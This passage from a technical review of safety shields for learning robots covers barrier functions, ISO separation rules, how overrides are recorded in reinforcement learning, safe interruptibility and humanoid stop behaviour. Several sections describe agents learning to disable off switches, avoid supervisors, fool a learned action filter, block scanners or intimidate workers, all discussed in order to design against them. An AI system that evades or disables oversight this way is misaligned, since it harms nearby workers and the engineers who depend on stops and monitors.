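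### Correcting an action instead of braking

A shield can also change an action just enough to make it safe. The usual tool for this is a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter requires

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. A system that always satisfies the condition can approach the edge but never cross it. At each step, the filter looks for the command closest to the agent's own that satisfies the condition.

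Suppose an arm must stay at least 0.3 m from a person, so $h$ is the distance between them minus 0.3 m, and $\gamma$ is 2 per second. If the person stands still, the arm may approach at up to 1 m/s from 0.8 m away and up to 0.2 m/s from 0.4 m away. If the person is 0.8 m away and walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the filter makes the arm retreat at 0.6 m/s or faster. The arm can do this only if it has room and can accelerate fast enough.

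Barrier functions are popular because they add little computation and leave the policy unchanged. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes their use with vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot motions.

Some barriers limit energy rather than distance. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in simulation to pick small objects out of a person's open palm, where some contact is hard to avoid. Their barrier caps the gripper's kinetic energy at 0.30 joules. For the assumed mass of 0.93 kg, this is a speed limit of 0.80 m/s, and the filter scales down any faster command without changing its direction. They then tested the filtered policy on a real arm with twelve people, and the force on the palm stayed below 10 N in all 360 handovers.

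The barrier probably contributed little to that result. By the ISO/TS 15066 formula, a gripper of that mass moving at 0.80 m/s would press on a free hand with about 133 N, far above the researchers' own limit of 50 N. A force of 10 N corresponds to about 0.06 m/s. The arm must have been moving well below its speed cap when it touched the palms, most likely because the policy had learned to approach slowly. DGUV's rules do not allow integrators to count that learned behavior.

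The assumed mass is also doubtful, since a gripper of this type weighs about 0.9 kg without the arm behind it. At the same speed, an effective mass of 4 kg would carry 1.3 joules, more than four times the permitted energy. Mulkana and colleagues can prove that the filter limits the speed, but whether that speed keeps the force harmless depends on figures they assume in the proof.

### A barrier function from ISO 10218

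*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) builds a barrier from the standard's separation rule. The controller assumes that the arm keeps moving for a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². It calculates the smallest distance between the arm and the person during that stop, and $h$ is this distance minus a margin of 0.25 m. It repeats this calculation 500 times a second for points on the arm and up to 18 points on the person's body.

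The researchers compared three controllers in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours, with the same recorded human movements.

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average speed, as a share of the planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional SSM | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.91% | not applicable |
| Barrier, with limited deviation | 789 | 92.91% | 81% |

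The second controller finished the most laps but missed more than a third of its waypoints, and its detours sometimes entered the operator's workspace. Limiting how far the arm could stray cut the average path error by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real arm.

Much of the gain over conventional SSM comes from a weaker assumption about people. The conventional controller treats the person as always approaching at 1.6 m/s, while the barrier uses the person's measured speed and acceleration and treats the acceleration as constant while the arm stops. Suppose an arm is moving at 0.5 m/s towards someone standing still 0.45 m away. The arm would stop 0.325 m short of the person, so the barrier is positive and permits the motion. If the person suddenly reaches for the arm at 1.6 m/s, the person and the arm meet after about 0.22 seconds, while the arm is still moving at about 0.33 m/s.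 Conventional SSM, with the same margin, would have required a separation of 0.94 m.

The real-world test shows the same weakness. When a person moved quickly towards the arm, $h$ sometimes became negative while the arm was still approaching, because the arm could not reverse quickly enough. The controller then braked the arm or backed it away. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin for such cases, but their measurements contradict their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety".

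The calculation can also finish too late. The solver missed its deadline in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. When this happens, the arm repeats its last command for another 2 milliseconds. One repetition is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a proof that requires a valid command in every cycle does not cover these cycles.

A barrier function works only if the arm always has an available command that satisfies the condition. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, point out that hand-designed barriers usually lack a proof of this. Their shield tests sample positions around the arm's current one and cuts away the parts of that region where collisions occur. It stops once a statistical test gives 99.5% confidence that at most 2% of the remaining region is unsafe. At five actions a second, that confidence level still allows for about 90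 regions an hour that exceed the 2% limit. The method also assumes that the surroundings hardly move, so it is better suited to protecting the bench from the agent than to protecting a person who walks up.

Filters that steer can also send a learning agent's arm to a place that neither the agent nor the integrator chose, perhaps one where it could trap a hand against a fixture. With a failsafe trajectory, the arm instead brakes along a path that the checker has already examined. Parma and colleagues tested only planned pick-and-place motions, so how their filter would interact with exploration is unknown.

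### What each guarantee assumes

| Assumption about | Thumm and Althoff's shield | SARA shield | Parma and colleagues' barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's position | Known within a fixed error | Known within a fixed error and delay | Known, along with speed and acceleration |
| The person's movement | At most 2 m/s | At most 1.6 m/s towards the robot | Constant acceleration while the arm stops |
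| The arm | Follows its path exactly | Follows its path within a known error | Reacts in 0.15 s and brakes at 2.5 m/s² |
| The surroundings | Known table | Known surfaces that could trap someone | Clear space around the planned path |
| Contact | Harmless once the arm has stopped | The person does not add to the impact | Avoided by a margin of 0.25 m |

An integrator can measure how far the arm strays from its path when carrying the heaviest permitted load, and enlarge the arm's capsules to cover that error. The agent must then be unable to exceed that load, because a heavier one would make the arm stop later than the checker's calculation allows for, as it would under ordinary separation monitoring. A limit on what the gripper can lift would protect against this too.

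Mapping the surroundings is manageable in a factory cell, where somebody can list every surface or scan the cell with a laser. It is much harder in a storeroom where people leave trolleys and boxes in new places every hour. With an outdated map, SARA shield could classify a clamping hazard as free contact. Some researchers are trying to do without a map. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a barrier filter for a remotely operated humanoid that uses the robot's own depth camera, and notes that a comparable method assumes known geometry, with onboard perception left to future work.

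SARA shield assumes that no part of a person's body moves faster than 1.6 m/s, although ISO 13855 assumes 2 m/s for a reaching arm. Raising the assumed speed would be easy, though it would make the robot somewhat less productive. But no reasonable speed covers everyone who runs, trips or falls. The assumption will usually hold among trained adults in a workshop, but it is likely to fail more often in places where children play.

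The assumption about harmful contact is harder to justify. SARA shield assumes a person can move at 1.6 m/s when it calculates where they could be, but ignores that speed when it calculates how hard the impact could be. If the arm moves a sharp tool at the permitted 0.42 m/s towards a free hand that is approaching at 1.6 m/s, the collision energy is about 23 times what the shield allowed for. People can also hurt themselves on a stationary machine, but the assumption is less convincing for an exploring robot because a worker who cannot anticipate the arm's next move may reach straight into its path.

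All three designs also require the person's position. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system in their experiments. Few workers would want to wear tracking markers every day, so practical shields will probably use cameras or scanners.

### From a proof to a safety rating

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) replaced the markers with cameras and neural networks. Their system estimates the person's pose, predicts how each joint will move over the next 0.4 seconds and draws a sphere around each predicted position. The researchers compared earlier predictions with people's recorded movements, then scaled the spheres so that each would contain the true position with 99.99% probability. This technique, conformal prediction, works with any predictor, but the guarantee holds only if people at work move like the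 people in the recordings. A monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs and replaces them with earlier predictions.

The predicted regions had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those based on the 2 m/s rule. The researchers then estimated the system's PFHd by multiplying three quantities:

$$\text{PFH}_d \le \underbrace{900{,}000}_{\text{checks per hour}} \times \underbrace{P(F)}_{\text{prediction misses}} \times \underbrace{P(D \mid F)}_{\text{a miss leads to contact}}$$

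On the test recordings, at most 1.3% of predictions missed the true position of at least one joint. To estimate how often a miss would be dangerous, the researchers placed the failed predictions at random around a simulated robot 265 billion times. Four placements led to a dangerous contact. After allowing for statistical error, the upper bound on dangerous contacts is $9.5\times10^{-7}$ per hour, just under the limit of $10^{-6}$ for PL d.

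This improves on accuracy scores for single images because it connects the network's mistakes to contacts with a person. But the number depends heavily on the test conditions. The test recordings show one person, and the calibration used half of the recordings of another. The researchers removed any motion faster than 2 m/s and assumed that the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. Somebody who takes parts from the robot all day might be there ten times as long. If the risk rose in proportion, the bound would fall into the range for PL b.

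A learning robot adds to this problem. As its policy changes, people may reach in sooner or stand somewhere else, and their movements may then differ from the recordings used for calibration. The 2 m/s rule takes up more space but does not depend on people behaving as they did during calibration. In the same simulation, it gave a bound of $1.6\times10^{-7}$, about six times lower.

Thumm, Frei and colleagues state that their bound on PFHd is "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d. Their system has a single channel, so it cannot meet category 3 by itself. It would also need fault detection and measures against software errors. Processing a frame took a median of 66 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, longer than the 40 milliseconds between frames. The researchers list real-time guarantees as future work.

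The checkers in the earlier shields also have no safety rating, though they should be easier to rate. Their proofs concern capsules and paths, and do not show that the program is free of errors or that the processor always finishes on time. A late approval is the smaller problem, because a separate controller could store the last verified braking path and start it whenever a new approval fails to arrive. A wrong approval is more dangerous, so the checker would have to be part of the safety function. But unlike a neural network that finds the person, the checker performs ordinary geometry, which engineers can specify, review and test.

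Certified sensors may solve part of this. Parma and colleagues report that manufacturers have begun to sell certified systems for tracking people in real time, following a 2022 IEC specification for vision-based protective devices. But a rated sensor does not make the whole function rated, just as a rated stop button did not in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Hartmann and colleagues write that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 links SSM to functional safety more explicitly than the 2016 specification did, so an integrator cannot treat the rating as a formality.

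Until someone rates the whole chain, an integrator can install a shield only in addition to rated limits, and those limits determine how fast the robot works. SARA shield could not have reached 92.6% with a fixed stop zone or a constant speed cap of 0.25 m/s.

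## What an agent learns from being stopped or corrected

When a light curtain stops a conventional robot, the program waits and then continues from the same line, and the stop doesn't change how it behaves in future. A learning agent may store the stop along with details such as the arm's position, the command, the lost time and the reward, and later training on that record can change its policy. Rated limits and shields work whatever the policy commands, but the policy can still adapt to them. Whether it adapts usefully or harmfully depends largely on what the engineers store after an override.

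### Three ways to override an action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts shields by how they change an action. Suppose an arm can move along a line at velocities from −1 to 1 m/s, the shield currently allows up to 0.5 m/s in either direction, and the agent commands 0.8 m/s.

Action replacement discards the agent's command and substitutes a safe one, which can be a failsafe action such as braking or a random choice from the safe range. Thumm and Althoff's shield uses this method, falling back on a braking path. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the agent's own, in this case 0.5 m/s, and barrier functions usually work this way. Action masking lets the agent choose only safe actions. If the agent picks from a short list, the shield removes the unsafe entries. For continuous commands, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the whole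 range, so 0.8 m/s becomes 0.4 m/s. This also slows commands that were already safe, so 0.4 m/s becomes 0.2 m/s.

Projection, failsafe replacement and random replacement all keep the arm within the limit, but they give the agent different experience to learn from. Projection moves every excessive command to the edge of the safe range, so the agent tries the edge far more often than the middle. With failsafe replacement, much of the agent's experience is of braking. Random replacement spreads the agent's attempts evenly over the safe range.

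### What goes into the record

After an override, the engineers can store the 0.8 m/s that the agent proposed or the speed at which the arm moved. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. The "naive" record pairs the proposed action with the result of the executed one. The "adaption penalty" record does the same but subtracts a penalty from the reward. The "safe action" record pairs the executed action with its result. The "both" option stores the penalised proposal and the executed action as separate entries.

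With projection, the arm moves at 0.5 m/s whether the command is 0.5, 0.6 or 0.8 m/s, so the naive record shows the same result for all three and gives the agent no reason to prefer the safe command. Storing the executed action correctly records what happens at 0.5 m/s but provides no information about 0.8 m/s, because the arm has never moved at that speed. Only the penalty makes 0.8 m/s score worse than 0.5 m/s.

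Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated balancing tasks, an upside-down pendulum and a drone flying in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and ran each configuration ten times. Every shielded agent stayed safe throughout, while the unshielded ones still broke the safety limits after their training had levelled off. On the drone task, replacement earned more reward on average than the other two methods, and its shield intervened less often.

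A penalty produced the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection. Agents trained with a penalty earned more than the average unshielded agent. Storing the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. The harm was clearest with PPO, an algorithm that assumes its training data come from the current policy, because a replacement action is often far from anything that policy would have chosen.

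Neither task involves a person or a robot arm, so the ranking may not hold for an arm working beside a person. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that a penalty can fail if the agent finds a way to avoid it without doing what the designer wanted. Thumm and Althoff stored the proposed action and set no penalty for overrides. But the agent lost one point for every step that ended short of the goal, so a stop still lowered its total reward by using up time.

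### Removing the shield after training

Krasowski and colleagues state that the safety guarantee holds only while the shield is between the agent and its environment. How badly a policy behaves without its shield should depend on the data it learned from.

Training on naive records doesn't teach a policy to prefer 0.5 m/s to 0.8, so it may well command 0.8, and the arm now moves at that speed. The policy may also rely on the shield for braking, since driving at full speed towards a worker is a good choice if something else always stops the arm in time. With executed-action records, the network has to extrapolate the value of 0.8 m/s from slower speeds. If faster was always better up to 0.5, it will probably rate 0.8 higher still. A policy trained with a penalty should do best, but the penalty only makes unsafe proposals rarer. At five decisions a second, a policy that the shield corrects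 in 1% of steps proposes 180 unverified actions an hour.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) describe a supervisor who keeps a self-driving car on the road during training but is absent afterwards. They argue that the policy should not learn to rely on such help. In a factory, the loss of help could be less obvious, for instance if an integrator copies a policy to a second cell where the cameras cover less of the bench. Engineers can estimate the reliance beforehand by logging how often the shield intervenes, or by running the policy in a simulator with the shield switched off. A low estimate is reassuring, but the robot still needs the shield.

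### Why SARSA avoids interruptions and Q-learning does not

Human interruptions can also distort what an agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The designer wanted the robot to fetch boxes, but the interruptions lower the average reward for going out below 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors. An agent could learn to disable its stop button by the same mechanism.

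Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not affect what it learns in the end. It should converge on the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. To get there, they treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the world:

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1-\theta I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

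Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy that replaces it during an interruption, such as "stand still". $I(s)$ indicates whether state $s$ calls for an interruption, and $\theta$ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. The proofs require $\theta$ to start below 1 and approach 1 over time, because an agent that always has to stop at the same place never learns what lies beyond it. The proofs therefore don't apply directly to a protective stop, which has to work every time.

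Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, respond differently to interruptions. Both keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, the total reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the old value part of the way towards a new estimate:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{SARSA:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{next}})$$

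Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state $s'$, whether or not the agent takes it, while SARSA uses the action taken in $s'$, even if a supervisor chose it.

Suppose an arm earns 10 for delivering a part, each step costs 1, and later rewards count in full. A short route past the worker takes two steps, so it is worth 8. A detour takes four steps and is worth 6. Halfway along the short route, a supervisor sends the arm back half the time, and it then needs nine more steps to deliver the part. The midpoint is therefore worth 9 if the arm continues and 1 if the supervisor sends it back. The two algorithms value the short route as follows:

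$$\text{SARSA:}\quad -1 + \tfrac12 \times 9 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 4 \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning:}\quad -1 + \max(9,\,1) = 8$$

An agent using SARSA takes the detour, because the detour earns 6 per delivery and the short route averages only 4. In general, if the supervisor intervenes with probability $p$, SARSA values the short route at $8-8p$, so the agent switches to the detour when $p$ exceeds 1/4. An agent using Q-learning keeps taking the short route because its value estimates don't account for the interruptions, and it averages two points less per delivery than it would on the detour.

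Orseau and Armstrong make SARSA safely interruptible with a small change. Their version, Safe-Sarsa, updates its values using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when a supervisor chose the action the agent actually took. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa cover agents that store their values in a finite table and keep trying every action in every state. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safely interruptible as easily.

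Whether interruptions affect Q-learning's estimates also depends on which action the software records. The calculation above assumes that it records "go back" whenever the supervisor sends the arm back. If it instead records "continue", the action the agent proposed, that action appears to lead to 9 half the time and to 1 the other half. Q-learning then averages the two to 5 and values the route at 4, as SARSA does. The table also includes a version with a penalty of 2 for each interruption.

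| Algorithm | Action stored after an interruption | Value of the short route | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | Executed ("go back") | 4 | Detour |
| Safe-Sarsa | Executed | 8 | Short |
| Q-learning | Executed | 8 | Short |
| Q-learning | Proposed ("continue") | 4 | Detour |
| Q-learning | Proposed, with a penalty of 2 | 3 | Detour |

This is harder when several robots share a bench. If a supervisor often stops one arm, its neighbour may learn that handing parts to that arm is slow. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) shows that conditions sufficient for safe interruptibility when agents learn from each other's actions are not sufficient when they learn independently. Independent learners need to detect interruptions so that the software can remove the affected observations.

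### Which stops an agent should learn from

If a separation monitor stops a robot arm whenever it passes close to a worker, the robot should learn to take a detour, which is better for both output and the worker. But if a supervisor stops the robot, it should not learn to avoid supervision, for example by working in a corner where the supervisor can't see it. Both kinds of stop look the same in the data, as a period when the arm doesn't move.

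Langlois and Everitt showed in two small grid worlds that choosing an algorithm doesn't resolve this. In the first, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Agents using Q-learning or a version of SARSA that works like Safe-Sarsa left the switch alone. Agents learned to disable it if they used ordinary SARSA or were trained with an evolution strategy, which searches for the policy with the highest total reward.

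In the second world, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random. This time, the agents that had left the switch alone drank the whisky, and those that had disabled it did not. An algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores this kind of damage. For a robot, the equivalent might be a motion that overheats a joint, so that the arm carries out later commands poorly.

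Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which changes to an action count as part of the world. This could work in a robot cell. When the separation monitor stops the robot, the software would store the action the agent proposed, so that the stop lowers the value the agent gives to crowding people. When a supervisor stops it, the software would store the executed action and use Q-learning or Safe-Sarsa, so that the agent's values stay the same. The software can tell the two kinds of stop apart because the safety controller already records which input triggered each one.

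Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting every run that contains a stop probably introduces a bias too. If most stops happen when somebody is close, the remaining data come mostly from times when nobody is nearby, so the agent learns little about working near people, which is the most important case.

Even when the stops are sorted, an agent can learn some bad lessons. A pose that hides the worker from the scanner saves the agent as much time as a detour. An agent can also get around a learned monitor. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. The monitor's test should therefore not depend on a network that the agent can fool.

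### An incentive to keep people away

Even with perfect sensors, the agent can gain by making people keep their distance. In the earlier separation example, a worker who steps back from 0.9 m to 1.19 m allows the arm to speed up from 0.65 to 1 m/s. Swinging wide, starting abruptly or pointing a sharp part outwards could all make the worker step back without breaking a speed or distance limit. The agent can learn such a motion without any concept of intimidation, by trying it by chance and receiving more reward afterwards.

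The strength of this incentive depends on how quickly people react. If a worker flinches and steps back at once, the robot saves time within the same task, and ordinary training reinforces the motion that caused it. If people gradually learn over a month to stay away from the robot, no single update connects their absence with the motions that drove them off. But engineers who keep whichever version of the policy produces the most parts per hour are selecting much as an evolution strategy does, and they could choose the most intimidating version without noticing.

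An agent trained only with recorded people, as in Thumm and Althoff's simulator, can't learn this, because a recording doesn't react to the arm. The risk begins when the agent trains with real people or with simulated ones that respond. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the robot then adjusts to people's feedback while people adjust to the robot. It reviews 20 studies that measured effects in both directions. Only one measured perceived safety and only one measured trust, so most of the studies would not have shown whether a robot made people uneasy.

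Coroiu and colleagues also ran a virtual-reality experiment on how a robot should keep its distance while moving around people. Some participants gave feedback whenever they wanted to, and others only when the system asked. Unprompted feedback was a better guide to how safe people felt. A factory could give workers a button for sending such feedback. It would be wise to keep the button presses out of the reward, though, because a robot penalized for them could avoid the penalty by driving workers away.

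Another remedy is to stop penalizing the agent for time that passes while someone is nearby. This removes its incentive to drive people away, but the agent also no longer learns to avoid crowding them. A compromise would penalize a stop only if the arm's movement closed the gap, which the monitor can calculate from the velocities of the arm and the person. An agent could still gain by parking the arm where people need to walk. The integrator should therefore also track how far from the robot people usually stand and investigate if that distance grows after a policy update.

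### Human corrections as training data

In much recent robot learning, human intervention is part of the method. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called HIL-SERL. An operator watches a real arm learn and takes over with a 3D mouse when the arm gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from. The software keeps two stores of experience. One starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other collects what happens during training. Human takeovers go into both, while the policy's own steps go only into the second. Each update draws equally from the two stores, so human actions carry extra weight.

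The agent receives no reward or penalty for the takeover itself. It receives a reward only when a separate image classifier classifies the task as complete. Luo and colleagues tested each finished policy in 100 trials, except for one whole-furniture assembly, which they ran ten times. The tasks included inserting a memory card and fitting a car dashboard. The HIL-SERL policies succeeded in every trial, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. An imitation learner, which received the same number of corrections on most tasks, succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average. The HIL-SERL policies took 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for the imitation learner.

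The corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 initial demonstrations but no corrections, the success rate fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan.

HIL-SERL's update rule takes the next action from the agent's own policy, as Safe-Sarsa does, and the software stores what the human did. If the agent kept its estimates in a finite table, it would therefore learn neither to seek takeovers nor to avoid them. But HIL-SERL uses neural networks, and Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long takeovers that finish the task. Such takeovers lead the system to overestimate how well it will do, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable. An agent that overestimates the value of situations from which a person usually rescues it has a reason to get into them.

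These results measure success at the task and provide little evidence about the safety of bystanders. During tasks that involve contact, a low-level controller limits the arm's commands so that random exploration does no damage, and that limit doesn't depend on the operator's reactions. The trained policy moves faster than the people who taught it, so an integrator assessing risk cannot assume the arm will move as it did in their demonstrations.

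In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) apply a related method to a much larger model. The robotics company Physical Intelligence built $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, which turns camera images and written instructions into motions, and first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot then practises a task while people label each attempt as a success or a failure and can take over to correct mistakes. A second network learns to predict how much longer the task will take. Comparing its predictions before and after an action shows whether the action helped more than expected. The model trains on all the data, good and bad, with an extra input that marks the better actions. Engineers can later set that input to get those actions.

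On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. The model learns in batches, whereas HIL-SERL sends new parameters to the arm throughout training.

The second network learns from how long past attempts took, including any delay or rescue. In the route example, it would average the uninterrupted deliveries, worth 8, with the interrupted ones, worth 0, and arrive at 4, the same as SARSA. If engineers collect data next to a separation monitor and leave the pauses in, the model should therefore learn to avoid whatever tends to cause pauses, either by keeping clear of people or by blocking the scanner's view of them.

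Research on learning from human corrections has continued to move quickly. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several newer methods that use corrections to fine-tune large robot models, including one that steers a model away from unsatisfactory motions. *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes tests on five tasks with a real arm, starting from 20 demonstrations per task. Its evaluation counts how often people had to intervene and also tests the final policies without intervention.

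The second test matters because the number of interventions can fall even if the robot hasn't improved. In HIL-SERL, the number fell to zero as the policies improved, and the separate trials confirmed the improvement. On a factory floor, it could also fall because the supervisor is bored or the robot makes its mistakes where nobody is looking. The problem gets worse if the system counts each correction as a penalty, as in some of the studies Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, because the agent then benefits directly when its mistakes go unnoticed. To check whether the robot has improved, the integrator could have a second person review randomly chosen recordings and mark where they would have stepped in.

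## When stopping is not safe

As a last resort, rated limits and shields protect people by stopping the robot. A machine's safe state is the condition in which it can be left without causing harm. For most fixed arms, the safe state is standstill, which the arm can maintain without power. With other machines, stopping can itself hurt someone, or the machine stays still only as long as a computer keeps working.

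### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

| Stop category | Power to the motors | A fixed arm | A walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Brakes clamp the joints, perhaps off the planned path | Falls |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine is at rest, then goes off | Stops under control, then the brakes hold it | Stops, then falls unless something supports it |
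| 2 | Stays on | Motors hold it still | Stands for as long as its balancing works |

A category 0 stop works even if the motion controller has crashed, but if the motors lose power 0.1 seconds before the brakes grip, an outstretched arm drops by roughly 5 cm. A category 1 stop avoids the drop because the motors hold the arm up until the brakes have closed. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, which makes restarting easy. A monitored standstill is a category 2 stop with a safety-rated check for movement. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, so it must end with the power off.

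Cutting the power to a robot arm is safe because its brakes need current to stay open. An electromagnet holds each brake open against a spring, and if the current stops for any reason, the spring closes the brake and clamps the joint.

### What all three methods take for granted

The separation formula has no term for what happens after the robot has stopped. Thumm and Althoff likewise assume in the proof for their shield that an arm at rest is safe. Force limiting depends least on stopping, because its speed cap keeps the first impact tolerable even if the arm keeps moving, but an arm that has trapped someone still has to stop pushing.

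So each method assumes that a stopped robot is harmless and will stay that way. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a study by a Siemens group, calls such a safe state "fail-passive", meaning that it "persists without energy or computation".

### A trapped hand and a held load

Suppose an arm presses a worker's hand against a fixture and a sensor triggers a category 0 stop. The brakes lock the arm in place, so it keeps pressing on the hand. DGUV recommends a stiffness of 75 N/mm for imitating a hand, and at that stiffness the force reaches the 140 N clamping limit after only 1.9 mm of compression. Each further millimetre before the brakes lock adds 75 N. The worker probably can't push the arm away, since the brakes are strong enough to hold its weight.

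The arm has to move to free the hand. Many arms have brakes that can be released manually, but gravity may then pull the arm down onto the trapped person. A controller could instead reverse the last few centimetres of the path, which were clear a moment ago. This works for both exploratory and programmed motions, as long as the controller stores the path itself and doesn't rely on the policy to find a way out. However, reversing requires a working computer and power, which a category 0 stop would immediately remove.

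The arm's brakes also don't secure the object in the gripper. If a vacuum gripper loses suction, a 10 kg tray that falls one metre lands with 98 joules of energy, 200 times what SARA shield allows for a blunt contact with a hand. In OSHA's example, a robot bears the weight of a box while a worker steers it. If the robot's grip failed, the worker would suddenly bear the whole weight. A spring-closed gripper keeps holding the tray when the power fails, but it would also keep holding a trapped finger. Whether it is safer for a failed gripper to release or hold depends on what is in it, and a learning agent may be choosing what it picks up.

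Engineers can handle most such cases on a fixed arm if they know about them in advance. They can add a valve that preserves the vacuum, restrict what the gripper may lift, or leave enough room around fixtures that no hand gets trapped. For a robot that has to balance, the only hardware remedy is to hold it up from outside.

### A humanoid behind a light curtain

The Siemens group built as much of a conventional safety system as it could around a Unitree G1 humanoid, to find out where conventional methods stop working. The robot walks between two stations along a conveyor, picking up a one-inch cube at one and dropping it at the other. The conveyor closes off most of the 3 by 1.5 metre workspace, and a light curtain covers the open side. The curtain and an emergency-stop button feed a fail-safe controller, and all three are certified components.

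When somebody breaks the curtain or presses the button, the controller sends the robot a stop message by radio. The protocol, PROFIsafe, numbers each message, adds a checksum and sets a deadline, so the robot also stops if messages fail to arrive. A program on the robot's onboard computer passes the stop to the G1's proprietary walking controller, which brings the robot to a balanced stand. The robot may not move again until an operator acknowledges the stop. The system has no contactors to cut the power, because without power the robot would fall.

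The group broke the response time down into steps.

| Step | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The curtain detects an intrusion | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| The input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configuration |
| The fail-safe controller completes a cycle | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| The radio message arrives | 30–39 ms, with a deadline of 192 ms | Measurement and configuration |
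| The robot's computer processes it | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
| The robot comes to rest | 0.3–1.0 s | Measurement from video |

The slowest values add up to about 1.1 seconds, which the group gives as the worst case. That total includes 39 milliseconds for the radio link, but the system tolerates messages that take up to 192 milliseconds, which would raise the total to 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.04 m in that time, 0.24 m more than in the group's worst case. If the robot is also walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s, it covers up to another 0.64 m. These are long distances for a cell of that size. The group limits the approach by restricting the robot's route and speed, but publishes no figure for the required separation.

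The certified equipment outside the robot accounts for only about 0.1 of the 1.1 seconds. The rest passes inside the robot, where the group could measure the time but could not certify it.

### Twelve stops without a fall

The Siemens group tested communication failures by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the wired uplink and stopping the fail-safe controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without toppling. The group says these times match the message deadline plus the stopping time. Even with the robot's processing time added, that sum is at most 1.21 seconds, slightly less than the slowest trial took.

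Twelve successes are encouraging but can't rule out frequent falls. If the trials were independent and typical of the robot's work, a true fall rate as high as 22% would still produce twelve stops without a fall about 5% of the time. In simulation, Sun and colleagues found that a humanoid could not stop safely from about 28% of the moments they sampled during a similar task. At that rate, the chance of twelve safe stops would be 2%. Either the G1's own controller stops much better than the simulated fallback, or the twelve trials missed the difficult moments.

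The four methods are also limited as tests because each interrupts the messages and none disables the computer that keeps the robot upright. The group's plan includes intrusions and emergency stops while the robot is walking, picking up objects and putting them down, with 20 to 30 trials of each where possible. It has not yet published stopping distances or failure rates from those trials.

### Why the last link has no failure rate

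The last PFHd in the Siemens emergency-stop sum was for the contactors. In the humanoid's cell, an ordinary onboard computer and the walking controller replace the contactors. The receiving program is written in a standard industrial language, but the computer it runs on has no safety rating. Nobody has established how often the walking controller fails to keep the robot balanced because of a software fault, a sensor dropout or a push it can't recover from.

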